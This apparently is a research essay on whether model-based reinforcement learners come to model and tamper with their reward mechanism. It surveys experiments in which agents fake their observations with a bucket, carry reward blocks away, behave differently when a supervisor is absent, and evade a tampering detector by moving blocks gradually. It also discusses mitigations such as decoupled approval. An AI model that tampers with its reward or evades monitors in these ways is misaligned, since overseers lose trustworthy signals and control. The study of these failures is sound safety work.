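In the Rooms tasks, MAMBA needed about 6 million steps of experience, while RL² and VariBAD needed about 100 million. Rimon and colleagues treat the agent in the Dreamer 3 column as MAMBA without the full-length encoding, which implies that it also received the reward. The gap between the last two columns therefore mostly reflects memory of earlier episodes, not the effect of the reward input. In Reacher-1, MAMBA and a Dreamer 3 agent with standard settings did about equally well in the first episode, and MAMBA did better in the second and third.

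Adding reward to the observation also changes what the model can imagine. In ordinary Dreamer, an imagined reward counts towards a plan's score but is not used to compute the next latent state. MAMBA's model learns to predict observations that include the reward, so an imagined delivery can lead to a latent state that records a reward of 1 or to one that records a reward of 10. The actor can therefore learn in imagination to deliver one box and then choose the better job. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument requires an agent that runs informative experiments like this one. MAMBA can learn to do so from many earlier tasks in which testing increased reward, which is easier than devising a new kind of experiment.

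### Later agents and what their memories contain

AdA, from DeepMind, is closer to MuZero. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its model predicts reward, value and policy up to four steps ahead, and a transformer supplies it with a summary of past images, actions and rewards. AdA adapted to new tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes, about as fast as human players. However, AdA receives a description of its goal in each task and mostly has to discover how objects combine, so its success is only weak evidence that a model trained on MuZero's targets would infer an unknown reward rule.

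Training on predictions seems to help when the reward itself encodes information about which action is best. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an 11-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use its reward to choose the best arm. An agent with a similar network, whose encoder learned by predicting the next reward and observation, found the optimal strategy.

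An agent can play well without keeping a clean internal record of the hidden setting. In simpler bandits, RL² earned close to the maximum, but its internal states matched exact Bayesian beliefs less closely than the predictive agent's states did. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) suggests one reason. A Bayesian observer of a biased coin reaches the same belief after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a recurrent network may store the two sequences differently. If rewards are noisy, a storeroom robot might store the order of its rewards as well as what they imply about θ.

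An agent can sometimes infer a hidden setting without seeing any rewards. In *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm was rewarded for sorting objects of unknown mass, with heavier objects going further to the left. The mass also affected how each object moved, so past states and actions contained a clue to it. Dreamer 2 scored 167.6, and a version whose latent state was trained to predict the true mass scored 87.7. Adding a separate network to estimate the mass, and feeding its estimates to the world model, actor and critic, raised the score to 554.7. Plain Dreamer may therefore fail to use a clue that its inputs contain, and putting the information into the latent state isn't always enough.

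### Cohen's video games

Michael Cohen uses a similar setting to argue that capable agents must model where their reward comes from. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, without knowing at first what scores points. To do well over all 50 plays, it has to notice when rewards arrive, then form and test hypotheses about what produces them. Cohen adds that an agent that found this strategy effective in new games would at least consider it elsewhere.

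The objectors replied that an agent could approach a new game as humans do, starting with ideas about what counts as success and how to make progress, and then adjusting those ideas to the game. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, an agent that looks for the cause of success is also looking for the cause of reward.

The experiments above support Cohen's claim that such tasks require learning from reward. When the goals were invisible, MAMBA did very badly without the reward input. The experiments also fit the objectors' description, since VariBAD starts each task with a prior learned from earlier tasks and narrows it as rewards arrive. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in ordinary games. But if a glitch adds points without any progress in the game, an agent that seeks points would exploit it, while an agent that uses points as evidence of success might ignore it. If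 no training game has such a glitch, we can't tell from good scores which kind of agent training has produced.

"Where reward comes from" can mean the rule that determines reward or the process that delivers it. A player of a new game needs to learn whether coins or defeated enemies earn points, but doesn't need to know how a program reads the score and delivers it as reward.

Cohen accepts a version of this point for chess. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably have a strong bias towards the hypothesis that winning produces reward, because a hypothesis that also describes the computer is much more complex. The same reasoning seems to apply to a series of ordinary video games. Cohen expects the bias to be weaker in agents that work in the real world, especially if they start with a pre-trained world model. Such an agent might already represent computers and need to add only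 the link to its own reward. RL², VariBAD and MAMBA start without any knowledge of computers.

### Reward rules outside the training tasks

Even an agent that infers the reward rule does so reliably only in tasks like those it was trained on. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that in an unfamiliar kind of task, VariBAD's inference will be wrong and its policy won't be able to use the result properly. If θ was always 1 or 10 in training, the model may not forecast 100 for the next box after a first payment of 100.

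Receiving the reward as an input doesn't ensure that an agent will use it. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 10,000 variations of a simulated two-legged walker, always with the same reward for walking. They then rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. A standard meta-reinforcement learning agent failed to follow the new rewards. During training it had needed to adapt to different bodies, but never to a different reward rule.

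Their own agent, MetaBFM, did better on these new objectives. Alongside its training on rewards, it learns features φ(s) of each state s without using reward. In a new task, it looks for the weights z that best explain the rewards received so far, by minimising

Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)ᵀz)²

and then acts to maximise the reward those weights predict. Its performance kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task used in training. On a robot benchmark, however, it failed at all five types of manipulation task held out from training.

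This method widens the range of reward rules an agent can infer, but z still describes only a rule that assigns a reward to each state. In the storeroom, the agent could learn that delivering a box earns a reward of 10 today. If the lamp is broken, pressing the switch changes the correct value of z, and the agent can find this out only from later rewards.

MAMBA could in principle predict the change in advance, because its latent state can change with each action. But if only the supervisor sets θ, and does so between episodes, the model could pass the setting test after one delivery and still fail the switch test.

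## Environments in which the agent can alter the reward mechanism

A model can learn how the agent's actions affect θ only if the agent can change θ during training. Most benchmarks prevent this. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that simulated environments isolate the reward channel from the simulated world, and that robotics laboratories often keep the machines that calculate reward away from the robot. A few research environments put part of the process that provides reward within the agent's reach.

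### Reward parameters on the floor

Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Two floor tiles each control one parameter, which switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on the tile. The designers want diamonds, but the parameters start reversed, so the grid rewards rocks. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both parameters when the agent passes. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the reward is 0 under both the starting and the corrected parameters. If the agent sets both parameters to +1 with the same objects there, the reward is 2 at every step.

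Everitt and colleagues work out how an optimal agent would behave under five designs:

| Agent design | Rule that scores a future state | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | The rule in force at that future time | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current rule, considering later changes | The rule in force now | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
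| Current rule, ignoring later changes | The rule in force now | Neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters itself, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The agent's best estimate of the intended rule | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual rule | The rule that would be in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

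The standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, so its plans account for changes to the reward rule. The two agents that score future outcomes with the current rule gain nothing from a more generous one later. One still predicts that a new rule would change its later actions, so it protects the old rule from the user. The other plans as if it will follow the current rule forever, so it has no reason to walk around the user. The direct learner treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended rule, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy.

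MuZero and Dreamer both learn to predict the reward they will receive at each future step. If their models included the two parameters, the agents would plan like the standard agent. If the models left the parameters out, the agents would score every future state by one fixed rule and might never touch the tiles. Their behavior could then resemble that of the design that ignores later changes, but an agent of that design can have a complete model of the tiles and leave them alone because of how it scores its plans.

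Everitt and colleagues also note that the formal description of the grid does not mark the tiles as part of a reward function; the designers interpret them that way. A world model could therefore track θ_diamond the same way it tracks a rock's position, as one more variable that affects reward.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can place up to four fake pictures over its view, and they move with it. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. Because the view can clear again, storing where the real diamonds are helps a model predict later observations. Dreamer's training therefore encourages its model to store their locations, while MuZero's does so only as far as the locations affect later rewards.

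These results describe optimal agents, which Everitt and colleagues derived on paper without training any.

### A supervisor and a bucket

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents with A2C, which learns a policy and a value function, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action. Neither has a world model. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps in 20 separate runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

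In one of their grids, the agent receives 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. If it takes a shortcut, it loses another 30, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor's presence is random in each episode, and the agent can see from the start whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid for agents that read a description of it, gives the shortcut's total reward in that case as 47.

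The supervisor works like a visible θ that no action can change. As with the storeroom lamp, a world model's reward loss would favour storing whether the supervisor is there. In this grid, behaviour does reveal something about the network, because an agent that takes one route under supervision and another without it must store and use that information. It doesn't have to predict when the supervisor will come or go.

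In another grid, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps into a cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees, since a sprinkler that watered all the tomatoes would look the same to the agent.

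A world model could learn whether the bucket really waters the tomatoes from what happens when the agent leaves the bucket's cell. After 20 steps in the bucket, a tomato that was watered at the start has a chance of 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of still being watered. A model that tracks the real tomatoes should forecast a drop in reward on leaving, while a model that treats the bucket as a sprinkler should forecast none. A2C and Rainbow make no such forecast and only have to learn that standing in the cell yields high reward.

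### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab is a 3D environment with no separate reward channel. A program writes each reward by moving a block, and the training code reads the reward as the distance between that block and a second one, the base. The agent can push or carry both blocks. Unlike standard MuZero and Dreamer agents, it also receives this distance as part of its observation.

The effect of tampering depends on which block the agent moves. Suppose the true reward is 1 and the agent moves the program-controlled block, increasing the distance by 20. The reading becomes 21, but the program repositions the block at the next step and the error disappears. If the agent instead moves the base block by the same amount in the opposite direction, every later reading is 20 too high, because the program places the other block relative to the base's original position. The position of the base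 block therefore works like θ.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
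|---|---:|---:|
| R2D2, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| R2D2, reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| R2D2, reward through the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| PPO from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| PPO from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

R2D2 is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and it uses a recurrent network for memory. PPO adjusts a policy directly. None of these agents has a world model. The 6% for R2D2 with a secure channel roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so. When its reward came through the blocks, R2D2 went straight to them, carried them away and ignored the apples. The 78% is imprecise because the rate varied by 20% across three training runs.

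The detector, a network trained to recognise tampering, penalised the agent and ended the episode when it predicted that tampering was likely. It stopped 98% of episodes with an ordinary R2D2 agent it had not seen before. An agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and got past the detector in 46% of episodes.

The approval agents receive a rating of an action's overall merit and maximise only the immediate rating. They collected apples until they came close to a block, then picked up the block. The decoupled versions choose two actions independently, carry out one and request a rating of the other. If an agent picks up a block while requesting a rating of a step towards an apple, the inflated rating goes to the step. Provided the tampering shifts all ratings equally, these errors favour no action on average,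 so training does not systematically push the agent towards picking up blocks. The PPO version tampered no more often than the agent with a secure channel.

### A reward the agent can reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a reward with a fixed upper limit. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need has a level h between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The total drive is

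D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which starts at 0.75. At each step the agent receives the reduction in D as a bonus, on top of a reward for reaching the goal. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can't exceed 0.75 in total.

In half of the runs, a button set all three needs to zero. Agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. They learned to solve KeyCorridor, a related task, in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it. The agents used PPO with a small convolutional network and had no world model, although their input included the current level of each need.

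The reward didn't favour giving up on the task. In the best routes Metoyer checked on 200 sampled layouts of DoorKey, the agent pressed the button once or twice, reached the goal and earned a discounted return of at least 1.46. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75.

The agents' choices also stayed close to random among seven actions, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. Random choice would press the button on 14% of steps, and the typical rates in the four DoorKey settings were 6%, 10%, 19% and 27%. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task and that its press rate adjusted to how fast the needs grew. One possible explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that a nearly random policy already collects most of the available bonus, so the rare goal reward must compete with frequent small rewards. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per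 press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

### Why a world model would include the mechanism

In these environments, the training data include changes to the reward mechanism that the agent caused. Suppose MuZero trains in the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a single diamond in the goal area. When the agent steps on the diamond tile, the reward changes from −1 to +1. As in the storeroom, a model that does not track the tile's setting can predict only an average reward, so the reward loss in both MuZero and Dreamer favours tracking the setting and predicting what the tile does. If the tile's appearance shows its setting, Dreamer's image loss also favours this.

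The two agents may differ when the goal area is empty, because stepping on the tile then has no immediate effect on reward. Dreamer can still learn what the tile does from the next image if the setting is visible, while MuZero has to learn it from later rewards.

The other environments allow more exact versions of the switch test. In REALab, a model that represents the mechanism should forecast one inflated reading after the agent moves the program's block, and a lasting increase after the agent moves the base. In DoorKey, such a model should forecast a bonus of 0.75 for pressing the button at the start. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step for ten steps and nothing else relieves it, a second press is worth only 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.012. A model that learned only that pressing the button gives reward would not predict this difference.

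Both MuZero and Dreamer would have to alter the reward mechanism often enough to learn from doing so, since MuZero's predictions are less accurate for actions it rarely takes.

### What tampering reveals about the agent

R2D2 carried the blocks away without a model to predict what would happen to them. To learn to do this, a Q-learner only has to move a block by accident, receive higher readings, and then raise its value estimate for moving blocks in similar scenes. It would learn to pick up apples in the same way. Its network may store where the blocks are, but it doesn't need to represent how they produce the reward.

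If MuZero or Dreamer tampered with its reward in the same environment, that behaviour alone would also not show whether its world model represents the reward mechanism. MuZero's policy output can learn to favour pressing a switch even if its dynamics network predicts no benefit. Dreamer's actor normally learns from imagined rewards, so repeated pressing is somewhat better evidence that its model predicts a reward for it. But the model could predict that reward as a fixed bonus for pressing, without a variable for the switch's setting.

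The absence of tampering also doesn't show that a world model fails to represent the reward process. Switching from approval to decoupled approval reduced tampering by changing which action received the feedback, while what the agent could observe about the blocks stayed the same. A planner might also leave a switch alone because pressing it would lose more reward than it gains.

Tampering would be stronger evidence if the agent did it before ever being rewarded for it. In the storeroom, the robot could first spend some episodes with the switch but no boxes, so that pressing the switch lights the lamp but nothing earns a reward. The experimenter then deletes these data, locks the switch and lets the robot deliver boxes with the lamp sometimes lit and sometimes dark. Finally, the switch is unlocked with boxes present. A plain Q-learner would not have learned to prefer pressing the switch.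 Dreamer could have learned from images in the first stage that pressing lights the lamp, and in the second that each box earns 10 when the lamp is lit. It could then combine the two in imagination, provided the second stage of training had not overwritten what it learned in the first. MuZero's training would have done little to teach it about the lamp in the first stage, because every reward and value target was zero.

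Even a press in the last stage could be a lucky generalisation, so the experimenter would still need to run the switch test and try editing the latent state.

### The untested case of a learned world model

No published study appears to have trained MuZero, Dreamer or a close relative in an environment where the agent can alter the reward mechanism, and then probed its latent state for that mechanism. Experiments on this kind of tampering, also called wireheading, are scarce in general. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes the closest earlier empirical work as studies of reward hacking, in which agents exploit loopholes in a reward function or bugs in a game.

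The closest model-based examples use versions of AIXI. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses the same software to demonstrate several kinds of tampering. These agents plan with explicit hypotheses about their environment, so their behaviour provides little evidence about what a neural network would learn to store in a latent state.

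In an online discussion, one commenter proposed an experiment that would come closer. An agent in a fully visible grid does a simple task near its starting point. Later in the episode, an automatic system elsewhere in the grid sets a row of buttons, whose final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the system sets the pattern to match the agent's success or failure, and in the other 1% it sets the reward at random. The agent could walk over and change the buttons, but the rule that turns patterns into rewards is moderately hard to learn.

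The commenter expected an ordinary agent trained by gradient descent to learn the task and never manipulate the buttons, if random changes usually led to a very bad reward. Even then, the commenter predicted, a sizeable fraction of model-based agents such as EfficientZero would learn to manipulate them. The fraction might depend on how well the agent had learned the easy task and how different the two courses of action were. Another participant broadly agreed, but argued that if the buttons were hard to reach and the agent didn't try them early, it would no longer want to press them by the time it could model their effects. The first commenter objected that an agent built to explore thoroughly would press the buttons once it had worked out how. The other participant doubted that even such an agent would be optimising for reward.

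Nobody specified how large "sizeable" is, and the incentive in this set-up is small. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a random reward is equally likely to be either, an agent that always completes the task averages 0.995. Perfect control of the buttons would add only 0.005 per episode. An EfficientZero agent might therefore learn how the buttons work from its reward and self-predictive losses, yet have almost no reason to press them. Counting the agents that press buttons would not detect this knowledge, so the experiment would also need to probe for the button pattern and examine the agent's reward forecasts for sequences in which it changes that pattern.
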